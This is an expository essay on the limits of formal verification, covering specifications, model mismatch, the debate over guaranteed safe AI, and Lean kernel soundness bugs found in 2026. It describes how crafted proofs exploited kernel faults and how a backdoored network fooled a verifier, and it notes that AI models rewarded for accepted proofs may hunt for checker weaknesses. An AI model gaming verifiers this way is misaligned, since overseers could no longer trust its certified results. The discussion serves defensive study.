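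For a verifier that costs c units per program, the expected loss from following its verdict is pr + (1 − p)ak + c. Comparing this with the loss from refusing every program, p, and from deploying every program, (1 − p)k, shows that the verifier is worth running when p lies between

(ak + c)/(ak + 1 − r) and (k(1 − a) − c)/(k(1 − a) + r).

Suppose k is 20 and c is 0.1. Then A is worth running if between 82% and 99.4% of programs are safe, and B if between 15% and 97.9% are. If only half the programs were safe, B would still be worth running but A would not. A would still catch 80% of the unsafe programs, but the hospital would lose less by refusing every program than by deploying those A accepted.

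## From a trusted verdict to a trusted system

Verifier B never accepts an unsafe program, so the hospital can rely on its acceptances whatever the base rate. But "safe" here means the program meets a formal requirement, and B's proof is about a mathematical description of how the program runs. The hospital, though, wants to know whether the machine on the ward will harm anyone.

### Four conditions

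Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof of safety guarantees that a deployed system is safe. Each can fail for the dosing program:

- If the verifier isn't sound, it may accept an argument with an invalid step.
- If the theory (the axioms and rules that the proof uses) contains a contradiction, it proves every statement, including "the dose is at most 100".
- If the specification doesn't express what people mean, the program may keep every dose below 100 mg when 100 mg is too much for a child.
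- If the model doesn't match the deployed system, the program may output 50 milligrams and the pump may deliver 50 millilitres.

The proof can't establish any of these conditions, because it depends on them. Proof checkers have bugs, and no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. But as Kang and Kim point out, many proofs can share one verifier, one theory and one set of definitions. Someone has to compare each deployed system with its model.

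### Why consistency is enough

Kang and Kim show that a consistent theory can't prove a false *safety* statement, even though it can prove other false statements. Let T be a theory with at least the basic axioms of arithmetic. As before, Viol(P, x, s) holds when running program P on input x for s steps produces a violation, and P is safe if this doesn't hold for any x and s.

1. Suppose T proves that P is safe, but P is unsafe.
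2. Then Viol(P, x₀, s₀) is true for some input x₀ and some number of steps s₀.
3. Checking this takes only a finite calculation, namely running P for s₀ steps. T can reproduce any such calculation, so T proves Viol(P, x₀, s₀).
4. It follows in T that P is unsafe.
5. T now proves both that P is safe and that P is unsafe, so T is inconsistent.

If T is consistent, then, every safety statement it proves is true.

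The argument works because a violation always shows up in a finite run, so it fails for liveness requirements. Let H be a machine that never halts, but suppose T can't prove this. (The halting problem guarantees that such machines exist if T is consistent.) Now add the axiom "H halts" to T. The enlarged theory is consistent, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof in T that H never halts. Yet it proves the false statement that H halts. A hospital that wants a proof that its program always produces a dose therefore has to trust more than the consistency of the theory.

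### When the specification misses the point

The requirement "never output more than 100" permits both a program that always outputs 0 and one that gives the same patient 100 mg every ten minutes. A better verifier can't find these faults, because it compares the program only with the specification, not with what the hospital intended.

Mathematicians face the same problem. Kang and Kim give the example of theorems about the zeta function. When the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof, the statement in the file is a theorem, but people still have to read the file's definition of the zeta function to check that it matches what number theorists mean.

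Even an impressive theorem can leave out a lot. In 2026 AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, which is also a programming language. Lean (2026) reports that an AI made the conversion, passed the library's test suite and proved the code correct. The theorem it displays amounts to this:

for all data within a size limit, and at every compression level, decompress(compress(data)) = data.

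No amount of testing could establish this for so many possible files. But two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy the equation, and they compress nothing. The equation also doesn't cover decompressing a file that this library didn't compress, which is what an attacker would supply. The library has other proofs, so these gaps may not be real weaknesses. But a reader who saw only this theorem and the word "correct" could easily believe more than the theorem supports.

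One way to check a specification is to write down outputs that everyone agrees are wrong and see whether it forbids them. If it permits a 100 mg dose for a newborn, the hospital has found a gap before it harms a patient. Like other tests, this covers only the cases somebody thought of.

### Vacuous proofs

Most specifications include assumptions about the input, and the program has to meet the requirement only when these are true. Suppose two people write the assumptions for the dosing program. One writes "the weight is below 300", thinking of kilograms, and the other writes "the weight is above 1,000", thinking of grams. No number satisfies both. A verifier can now accept any program at all, even one that outputs 500 for everyone:

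1. The weight is below 300, by the first assumption.
2. So at least one of these is true: "the weight is below 300" or "the dose is at most 100".
3. But the weight isn't below 300, because it is above 1,000.
4. So the dose is at most 100.

Every step is valid, but the proof is *vacuous* because no patient satisfies both assumptions. The verifier is sound, the theory is consistent, and the theorem is true, since there is no patient for whom it could be false. The fault is in the specification. Entering the two assumptions as axioms, instead of as conditions of a single theorem, does more damage because it makes the theory itself inconsistent and every later proof in it worthless.

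A developer can rule out a contradiction among the assumptions by producing one input that satisfies them all. The developer can also ask the verifier to prove something absurd from the assumptions, such as 0 = 1. If it succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory, but a failure does not rule out a contradiction, because the verifier may not have found the proof.

Assumptions can also be consistent but far too narrow. "The weight is above 200 kilograms" passes the first check, since a few patients weigh that much, but a proof that relies on it is useless for almost all patients. Someone who knows the hospital's patients has to check which of them the assumptions leave out.

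### When the model misses the machine

A proof about a program treats the program as a mathematical object. To apply the proof to a machine, somebody has to decide what each symbol stands for, for example, that x is the number the nurse typed and the output is the dose that reaches the patient. Kang and Kim call this mapping the *schema*. The schema is a definition within the theory, so no derivation can show that it is wrong. People can check it only from outside the theory, by comparing the model with the machine.

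Even a small mismatch between the proof's assumptions and the real machine can matter. Suppose the dosing program allows a dose only if it keeps the patient's total at or below 100 mg, and the proof uses natural numbers, which have no upper limit. If the patient has had 90 mg and someone requests 200 mg, the total is 290 and the program refuses. But if the machine stores numbers in 8 bits, sums start again from 0 when they reach 256, so it computes 290 − 256 = 34 and approves the dose. The proof is valid for natural numbers, but it doesn't cover the machine's 8-bit arithmetic.

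Kang and Kim trace the sandbox escape of July 2026 to a mismatch of this kind between the tested model and the deployed system. Pure mathematics has no such gap, because its theorems are not about deployed systems.

### Faults in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and follows a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies in agreement. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications and running the systems on simulated faulty networks and disks.

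| Location of the bug | Bugs | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The specification expresses what people mean |
| Verification tools | 3 | The verifier is sound (in two of the three cases) |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disks | 11 | The model matches the deployed system |

Verdi's server, for instance, relied on one call to the operating system to return a client's whole request. Networks sometimes deliver a request in pieces, and an incomplete request crashed the server. Chapar depended on a reliable network, so when the network delivered an old message twice, the server could overwrite newer data with older data. One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification didn't require servers to carry out each request exactly once. Two of the three tool bugs could make the tools report an incorrect program as verified, while the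 third only prevented verification.

None of the 16 bugs was in a protocol, although the researchers spent more than eight months on a search that specifically included protocol bugs. They found many protocol bugs among the known bugs in mature but unverified systems. This is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. The breakdown in the table is weaker evidence because it covers only three prototypes. It also excludes bugs in the operating systems, the core verifiers and the hardware, so it doesn't show how often those fail. But it does suggest where to test. The connecting components typically have only a few hundred lines, and tests that Fonseca and colleagues aimed at such places detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

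Some verification teams publish their assumptions, so users can at least see what they are trusting. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues stated that their proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel assumed that the compiler, hand-written assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct. Later work removed the compiler from this list for some processors by proving that the compiled program matches the C code. The hardware assumption is harder to remove. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

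Kiran Gopinathan's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a similar examination of the Lean compression library. In April 2026, Gopinathan had the AI model Claude attack the library, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 *fuzzers*, programs that test a system with many altered inputs, for about 19 hours. It found two faults in 105,823,818 runs.

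One bug was in the part of the library that opens ZIP archives. This code reads a size from the archive and requests that much memory without checking it against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte file whose recorded size is several exabytes therefore crashes the program. Nobody had specified how the code should handle such a file, or proved anything else about the code.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only about 23 bytes, and the program can write far more than that. This is the same error as in the 8-bit dosing machine, on a larger scale, and every version of Lean 4 up to that time had it.

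The fuzzers found no memory errors in the library's own code, which Gopinathan considers the remarkable result. This tests the theorem less than it seems to, because the tools mainly detected crashes and memory errors, and Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in programs that nobody has proved correct. The tools might not have detected a decompressor that returned the wrong data without crashing.

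The case also shows how easily people lose track of what a proof covers. Gopinathan at first describes all the code under test as verified, including the archive handling, but later explains that the archive reader had no theorems. A user who hears only that the library is "verified" is even less likely to know which parts the proofs cover.

### An older dispute

Computer scientists were debating these gaps long before AI wrote proofs. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, discussing it and using the result. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. Proof assistants have largely removed the need for people to check the steps, because a kernel can check a million of them. The argument still applies to specifications, because people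 have to read those.

James Fetzer raised the model gap in 1988. He argued that a program running on a machine is a physical thing, so no proof can guarantee what it will do. Several computer scientists replied angrily that verification had never promised this, since a proof concerns a mathematical model and engineers need other evidence about the machine. Both sides accepted that the gap existed, but they disagreed about whether it discredited verification or only showed its limits.

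### Guaranteed safe AI

The same disagreement has returned on a larger scale. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees, which they would obtain from three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states in terms of that model which effects are acceptable
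- a verifier, which shows that the AI, or a particular output of it, meets the specification relative to the world model.

For the hospital, the world model might cover the pump, the nurses and the way patients absorb the drug. The specification could then limit the amount of the drug in a patient's blood instead of the number on a screen, which is much closer to what the hospital cares about.

The guarantee may be a proof that harm never happens in the model, or only an upper bound on its probability. Martinez Suñe stresses this in reply to critics who think the approach promises a failure rate of zero.

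Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets the specification for n steps in the model. Then the probability that it does so in the real world is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand, a proof that covers 1,000 steps gives only a 37% guarantee. Raising this to 99.9% requires an ε of about one in a million. By the rule of three, supporting that figure with data alone takes about three million independent comparisons between the model and the world, with no mismatches. Developers still need to test even with the proof, but they are now testing the model, which they can reuse for other AI systems.

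Those comparisons must also cover situations like the ones the AI will create. A system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may choose plans for which the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of this problem in specifications, where a stand-in for "harm" may match people's judgement in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it.

### Has the difficulty only moved?

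In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, tells the proposal's supporters that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough, and he would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He supports formal verification as one method among several.

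Andrew Dickson made a similar argument in 2024. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, quotes and answers it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in its landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely on Mars, or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software from running. Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

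Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They propose including uncertainty in the model, and they also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a plan succeeds if the planner predicts one course of events well enough, whereas a safety guarantee needs a model that covers every relevant effect of everything the AI is allowed to do. People may also be unable to read or check the AI's own model.

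They also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it matters because people can criticise, test and monitor a written assumption. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true, and some approaches need weaker assumptions than others.

Ammann argues that a world model needs to be accurate but not exact. For example, it can put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. If the model allows for everything the real system can do, a proof about the model carries over to the real system. This is over-approximation applied to the world instead of a program, and it has the same drawback. Suppose the hospital's model allows for anything a nurse might conceivably do, including giving ten doses in a row. Then no dosing program is safe in the model,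 so the verifier rejects them all. To accept any program, the hospital has to exclude some behaviour from the model, and no proof can establish that real nurses never behave that way.

A response below Ammann's reply, apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, makes this the central objection. It calls the claim that people can build sound, non-vacuous over-approximations "risible" and the whole proposal vaporware. Another participant thought that was unfair to a research programme less than a year old.

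Ammann recommends a monitor that compares the world with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. The rejoinder objects that such a monitor would be pointless if people really had a guarantee, but the guarantee holds only while the model is right. It makes sense to have both, because the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. The monitor needs enough time to act. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier checks only that the backup system could still recover over the next few steps. This is much easier to prove than lasting safety, though the proof also depends on the model.

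The sharpest disagreement over a concrete case was about DNA synthesis machines, which Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested making provably safe. Hatfield-Dodds took this to require a proof that each DNA sequence is harmless to people, which he thought would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In the discussion below Ammann's post, Omohundro replied that they had meant only that a biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences and the machine would provably make only those.

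In that version, moving the difficulty helps a great deal, because a short program can check whether a sequence is on the list. Deciding what belongs on the list remains hard, but experts can do it one sequence at a time. The drawbacks are that the machine refuses every harmless sequence the board hasn't approved, and the designers still have to make sure that nobody can physically bypass the check.

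Omohundro agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that verifying today's large neural networks directly is unlikely to be practical. He would treat their outputs like proof-carrying code, with a simple gatekeeper that checks a proof of each solution before the solution can affect anything. He also argues that a complex system with no proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will find and exploit its weaknesses. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that anyone can write an adequate specification for such an AI's behavior among people.

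Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. It suits fields that scientists understand well and that aren't dominated by chaotic behaviour, such as the control of electrical grids. The rejoinder objects that supporters point to such closed fields when asked whether the approach is feasible, and to the dangers of advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. Ammann argues that the approach still matters because narrow applications could protect software, power and water supplies against a dangerous AI, even if they don't make that AI safe.

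The critics have shown, and the proposal's supporters agree, that a guarantee about a model doesn't apply to the world until someone has justified the model. But good enough models may still be possible, and the supporters can point to verified software, where proofs have removed whole classes of faults, and to cases like the DNA list, where a well-chosen specification turns an impossible proof into an easy one. The supporters haven't yet demonstrated such a guarantee for a powerful AI system that interacts freely with people.

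The main public effort to build the necessary tools, Safeguarded AI, has since narrowed its aims. The British research agency ARIA is spending £59 million on the programme, which Dalrymple directed before Ammann. It originally aimed partly to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely now and makes cybersecurity the first focus. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple attributed the change to the speed of AI progress, which had made it less useful to train specialised AI for the programme's tools. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA asks for proposals for software whose key security properties have machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

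Ammann expects that as AI takes over proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which the critics had identified as the difficult part. The programme therefore spends part of its money on tools that help people examine both, for example by generating surprising cases that a specification permits.

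## Errors in the verifier itself

A verifier is also a program, so even one designed to be sound may have a bug. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are therefore designed to limit the damage a bug can do.

### Keeping the trusted part small

A proof assistant contains a lot of code that helps people find proofs, and AI models now write many proofs too. Neither the code nor the models have to be reliable, because every finished proof goes to the *kernel*, a much smaller program that checks each step against the rules of the logic. If the search code produces a bad proof, the kernel rejects it and the user loses only some time. Only a bug in the kernel, or in something the kernel runs on, can cause the proof assistant to accept a bad proof.

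The worst theorem a kernel can wrongly accept is "False", a statement that should have no proof. Anyone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of False can derive any other theorem from it, including the theorem that an unsafe program is safe.

A second defence is to have other programs recheck the proof. Lean can export a finished proof to a file, and anyone can write a kernel that reads it. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean's developers named four kernels: the official one in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean. They argued that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that no single kernel would catch.

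The website Lean Kernel Arena runs such checkers on a shared collection of valid and invalid proofs. According to Breitner (2026), it had five checkers in February, three of them complete. By late November it had 36, including one written in COBOL. It has also tested a checker that rejects everything, which correctly rejected all 42 invalid proofs but also rejected all 94 valid ones (Lean Kernel Arena, *Checker "always-reject"*).

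The third defence is to prove that the checker is correct, though something still has to check that proof. Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light, has a correctness proof that covers its machine code. The lean4lean project includes work towards such a proof for Lean.

### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026, a researcher named Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of False. The search found seven ways to make Rocq accept one and none that worked on Lean's official kernel.

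Lean 4.32.1, released on July 22, fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). An attacker could exploit the bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

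Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's disproof, written with AI assistance, was invalid, but it passed Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

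Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained what had happened in a postmortem quoted at length by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Two unrelated bugs were involved:

- When a definition used one data type inside another, the official kernel replaced part of it with a simplified version. A parameter that the inner type never used disappeared in the process, so the kernel never checked it.
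- Nanoda did check the parameter. But when an expression read a field from a value, the old version didn't verify which type the field belonged to.

According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the unchecked parameter in Kumar's proof contained an expression that read a field from a value of the wrong type. The official kernel did not check this expression, and the old version of nanoda accepted it. Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week when the official kernel's bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

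Kiran Gopinathan, who had attacked the Lean compression library in April, reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. In the notes for version 4.32.2, Lean (2026) warned that the bug could be exploited even through comparator, and urged people who check possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. Version 4.33.0, released on August 10, fixed three more soundness bugs, one of which also affected comparator unless the user ran an external checker such as nanoda (Lean, 2026).

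Then Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three further routes to False, found with the company's internal models. Lean (2026) describes all three in the September notes for version 4.34.0, though the fixes had already appeared on August 21 in version 4.33.1. The independent checkers had mixed results:

| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | No such fault, but an old version accepted the proof through its own bug | Had the same fault |
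| Equality cache | Rejected both exploits | Rejects both in the Arena's tests |
| Test for propositions | Accepted the false proof | Probably unaffected |
| Overflowing counter | Unaffected | Runs on the same faulty runtime |

The overflowing counter was in Lean's runtime, which supports the kernel as well as ordinary Lean programs. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when none are left. The counter had only 32 bits, so an attacker with at least 18 GB of free memory could create enough references to make it wrap around. The kernel would then keep using memory that the runtime had freed, and the attacker could use this to prove False. The runtime bug that Gopinathan's fuzzers found was also an overflow.

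### An equality test that changed its answer

A kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal. For example, a proof of 4 = 4 also counts as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, because 2 + 2 computes to 4. In Lean's logic, no program can decide this kind of equality in every case. The kernel's test is therefore sound but incomplete. It never accepts unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. Normally this only means the kernel rejects a valid proof and the author has to spell out a step.

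True equality is *transitive*: if v0 = v1 and v1 = v2, then v0 = v2. In the notes for version 4.33.1, Lean (2026) explains that the kernel's test isn't. For some expressions it gives these answers:

- v0 = v1: yes
- v1 = v2: yes
- v0 = v2: no

The kernel's equality test is not transitive because it simplifies the two expressions it is given and compares them, without searching for a third expression that would connect them. *How (not) to prove typed type conversion transitive* (Leray, 2025) contrasts a specification of equality, which includes transitivity, with an algorithm of this kind. The notes attribute the lack of transitivity to incompleteness, but some incomplete tests are transitive, such as one that accepts only identical expressions.

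To save time, the kernel cached the equalities it had found as groups of equal expressions. Once it had confirmed v0 = v1 and v1 = v2, all three expressions were in one group, so it accepted v0 = v2 as well. The cache never caused it to accept a false equality, because it only combined true ones. But whether the kernel accepted an equality now depended on which equalities it had checked before.

The first exploit used this to corrupt a rule of induction. To prove something about every natural number, we can prove it for 0 and then prove it for n + 1 on the assumption that it holds for n. That assumption is the *induction hypothesis*. When a user defines a new data type, Lean's kernel generates a similar principle for it in two passes, one for the statement of the principle and one for the rule that computes with it. In each pass, it has to work out which components of a value belong to the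 new type, because each of those needs an induction hypothesis. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker defines a type with a component that the kernel recognizes as belonging to the type only if its equality test answers "yes" to v0 = v2.
2. In the pass for the statement, the test answers "yes". The statement therefore includes an induction hypothesis, and one of its cases expects four arguments.
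3. In the pass for the rule, the test answers "no". The rule supplies only three arguments.
4. When the kernel applies the rule, the next argument fills the gap. The attacker has arranged things so that a proposition now turns into the type whose two values are "true" and "false".
5. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. "True" and "false" are now both proofs of one proposition, so they are equal, which is a contradiction.

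Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* explains how an attacker can control the two answers. The kernel first compared the two expressions' *hashes*, which are numbers computed from their contents, and skipped the groups if the hashes differed. The exploit uses constants that make the hashes match in the first pass but not in the second. An ordinary proof is very unlikely to do this.

The attack was possible because the equality test wrongly answered "no" in step 3. Normally, the worst result of a wrong "no" is that the kernel rejects a valid proof. Here, another part of the kernel took the "no" to mean that there was no equality, rather than that the test had failed to find one, and used it to build something. The false rejection inside the kernel thus led the kernel as a whole to accept a false proof.

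The fix replaced the groups with a plain record of the pairs already tested. The kernel can still miss v0 = v2, but it now does so consistently, so the two passes agree. Lean's developers also added a check that each generated rule produces a result of the type given in its statement. Some incompleteness will remain because undecidability makes such gaps inevitable, as Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "corner-cases/alg-conv-trans-acc"* points out.

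### When "don't know" counts as "no"

The faulty test for propositions involved a similar confusion. Lean forbids extracting data from a proof because it treats two proofs of the same proposition as equal, even if they contain different data. To enforce this ban, the kernel has to determine whether something is a proposition. When the test was inconclusive, it returned "no", so the ban didn't apply. An attacker could then extract "true" from one proof and "false" from another that counted as equal to it. The repaired kernel rejects the expression if the test is inconclusive.

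Counting "don't know" as "no" is safe for the hospital because "no" keeps a program out, but in the kernel "no" lifted a restriction. Nanoda had the same mistake, so it accepted the false proof too.

The second exploit of the equality cache relied on both bugs. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, the exploit made the kernel classify something as a proposition in one context but fail to recognize it as one in another.

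### Outside the kernel

A user can also trust more than the kernel without noticing. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a very short "proof" of the theorem that appears with check marks in Lean's editor. It relies on native_decide, a command that uses the result of compiled code instead of having the kernel do the calculation. If we ask for one byte of a string at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire string. Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, which is a contradiction.

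The kernel worked correctly here. Using native_decide adds an axiom that the compiled result is right. Lean shows this axiom when a user lists the axioms a theorem depends on, but a user who looks only at the check marks would miss it.

Many automatic verifiers don't have a kernel. They turn a question about a program into a logical formula and pass it to a solver. If the solver reports that no violation exists, the user has to trust the whole solver unless it also supplies a proof. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a popular solver, could invalidate the verification of cryptographic programs. TBTL found the bug while testing its own verifier.

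### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Verifiers for neural networks usually treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round after each step because they use *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits.

Suppose a small network computes a dose by adding 536,870,912 to its input and then subtracting the same number. If the input is at most 100, so is the output, and a proof about real numbers will confirm it. But in the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers of this size are 64 apart:

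1. For an input of 100, the exact sum is 536,871,012.
2. The two nearest available numbers are 536,870,976 and 536,871,040. The second is closer, by 28 to 36, so the computer rounds to it.
3. Subtracting 536,870,912 leaves 128.

Rounding errors can lead a verifier to certify a network that gives wrong outputs. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues used them to hide a backdoor in a network, and a leading verifier that was supposed to give exact answers missed it. Nobody would train a network like this by accident, but someone might build one to fool a verifier. In the same year, Jia and Rinard found inputs that contradicted a verifier's robustness certificates, which showed that rounding errors also matter for networks that nobody has rigged.

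The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding. It can allow for this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, though this makes it slower. This protects only the verifier's arithmetic, because the deployed network may add its numbers in a different order on different hardware and get slightly different results. A fully sound certificate therefore has to cover every order the network might use.

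Other soundness errors are ordinary programming bugs, which can be hard to notice. If one verifier certifies an image that no other verifier can settle, and no attack succeeds, nobody knows whether the certificate is right. The benchmark SoundnessBench solves this problem with networks trained to have harmful inputs that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. A verifier that certifies such a case is wrong, and the benchmark has exposed bugs in leading verifiers this way.

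For most images, rounding errors are probably far smaller than the correct label's margin over the others, so they should invalidate few of the certificates behind published accuracy figures. But a certificate doesn't show which images are the exceptions.

### How much a second checker helps

Suppose a false proof has a one in a thousand chance of getting past Lean's official kernel, and the same chance of getting past nanoda. If the two kernels fail independently, the chance that both accept it is one in a million. If nanoda shares a fifth of the official kernel's faults, the chance is about one in 5,000. The second checker still helps, but the risk is 200 times higher than if the failures were independent.

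The fifth is close to what happened in 2026. Five of the faults fixed in July and August mattered to people who check other people's proofs: the four in the table and the additional comparator bug fixed in version 4.33.0. Nanoda had one of them. But five is a very small sample, and because people found all five in the official kernel, we can infer little from them about how many faults nanoda has of its own, like the one the Collatz disproof needed.

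Checkers that share code are more likely to share faults. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel and is "not really an independent implementation". That is why it had the Collatz bug. But separately written kernels can share faults too, as nanoda's mistake about propositions shows. In the Arena's November results, six of the 36 checkers accept the same invalid proof about a generated rule. Two pairs of these checkers appear from their names to be closely related, so there may be only four separate mistakes.

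One checker can reject a false proof that another accepts. Lean4lean probably rejects the false proof that got past nanoda, and a current nanoda rejects the exploits of the other three faults in the table. Requiring both to accept would therefore probably have stopped all of them, but it would also cause more false rejections. Lean4lean rejects 7 of the Arena's 150 valid proofs, including a large one about the equations of fluid flow. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* explains that a rejection by nanoda in the Arena may only mean that the program crashed or failed in some other way.

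The current official kernel rejects all 97 of the Arena's invalid proofs. This is reassuring about known faults, but several tests exist only because someone had already broken a kernel that way. Nobody knew at the time that version 4.28.0 accepted the exploits of the equality cache.

### Proofs written to pass

All three of Selsam's exploits need deliberately constructed input. A mathematician who makes a mistake in a proof doesn't also accidentally choose constants with matching hashes or create billions of references to one object. The bugs of 2026 therefore hardly reduce the confidence that an acceptance justifies when the proof was written in good faith.

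Errors in the kernel matter much more when whoever writes the proof is looking for anything the kernel will accept. The writer could be an attacker, or an AI model that developers reward for accepted proofs during training. Lean's kernel is public, so either can study it for weaknesses, much as the builder in Theorem 9 works out the tester's window.

Rute (2025) anticipated this when discussing tools for checking AI-generated proofs and proofs submitted for bounties. Rute wanted Lean's developers to treat a failure of such a tool as seriously as a kernel bug, even if the fault was technically outside the kernel, and suggested that especially cautious users run several external checkers.

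The Collatz disproof was easy to catch because its conclusion was sensational. If Kumar had used the same two bugs to prove that a dosing program is safe, the conclusion would have seemed ordinary, and probably nobody would have looked for a fault in the kernel.

### What belongs in a kernel

De Moura described the Collatz bug as "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". The distinction is fair, because logicians have proved Lean's theory consistent, assuming a slightly strengthened version of ordinary set theory. But the distinction doesn't help someone who has relied on the faulty program. De Moura's more practical point was that checking proofs with two independent kernels still works if people keep both up to date, because the false proof needed a different bug in each.

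Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded in the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He concedes that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs and may have more, but his title raises a good design question. In Isabelle's main logic, code outside the kernel constructs new data types and must derive facts about them from more basic rules. If that code omits a parameter check, the derivation should fail. In Lean, the kernel handles data types itself, and both the Collatz bug and the first exploit of the equality cache went through that part of the kernel. Moving data types out of the kernel would not have prevented the overflowing counter.

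Isabelle belongs to a tradition in which the kernel performs the steps of a proof without recording them. In an online comment, nrds quotes a comparison with a lecturer at a small blackboard, who erases the earlier parts of a proof to make room for the later ones. This saves memory, but by default it leaves nothing for a second program to check. Nanoda can recheck Lean's proofs only because Lean can export them. nrds also disputes Paulson's claim that Lean wastes memory by keeping enormous proofs with every definition written out.

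Simplicity also makes a kernel slower. Breitner wrote a deliberately naive kernel called mini, which declines 45 of the Arena's 150 valid tests. One of these is Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which the official kernel checks in about 34 minutes. Some of the official kernel's complexity therefore makes large proofs practical to check, and the faulty equality cache was one such shortcut.

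The two approaches can be combined. In Lean's theory, a few fixed data types can express all the others, so a second kernel could accept only those and require every other type to be derived from them. It would probably be slow, but it would not need the code for processing complicated definitions, which is where the official kernel failed to check the parameter in Kumar's disproof.

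## Whether a verifier can vouch for itself

One way to look for faults in a verifier is to run it on its own code, but a fault may be the reason it accepts itself. Philosophers have studied a simpler case of using a method to support its own reliability.

### The gas gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, whose car has a reliable gas gauge. She has never checked whether it is reliable. Every day she reasons like this:

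1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
3. So today the gauge was right.

After many days Roxanne concludes that her gauge is always right. Vogel calls this *bootstrapping* and uses it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Her eyesight, her gauge and her generalising from many cases are all reliable, so the theory implies that her conclusion is justified, even though she has never looked into the tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* compares such reasoning with an example from Thomas Reid, who thought it ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

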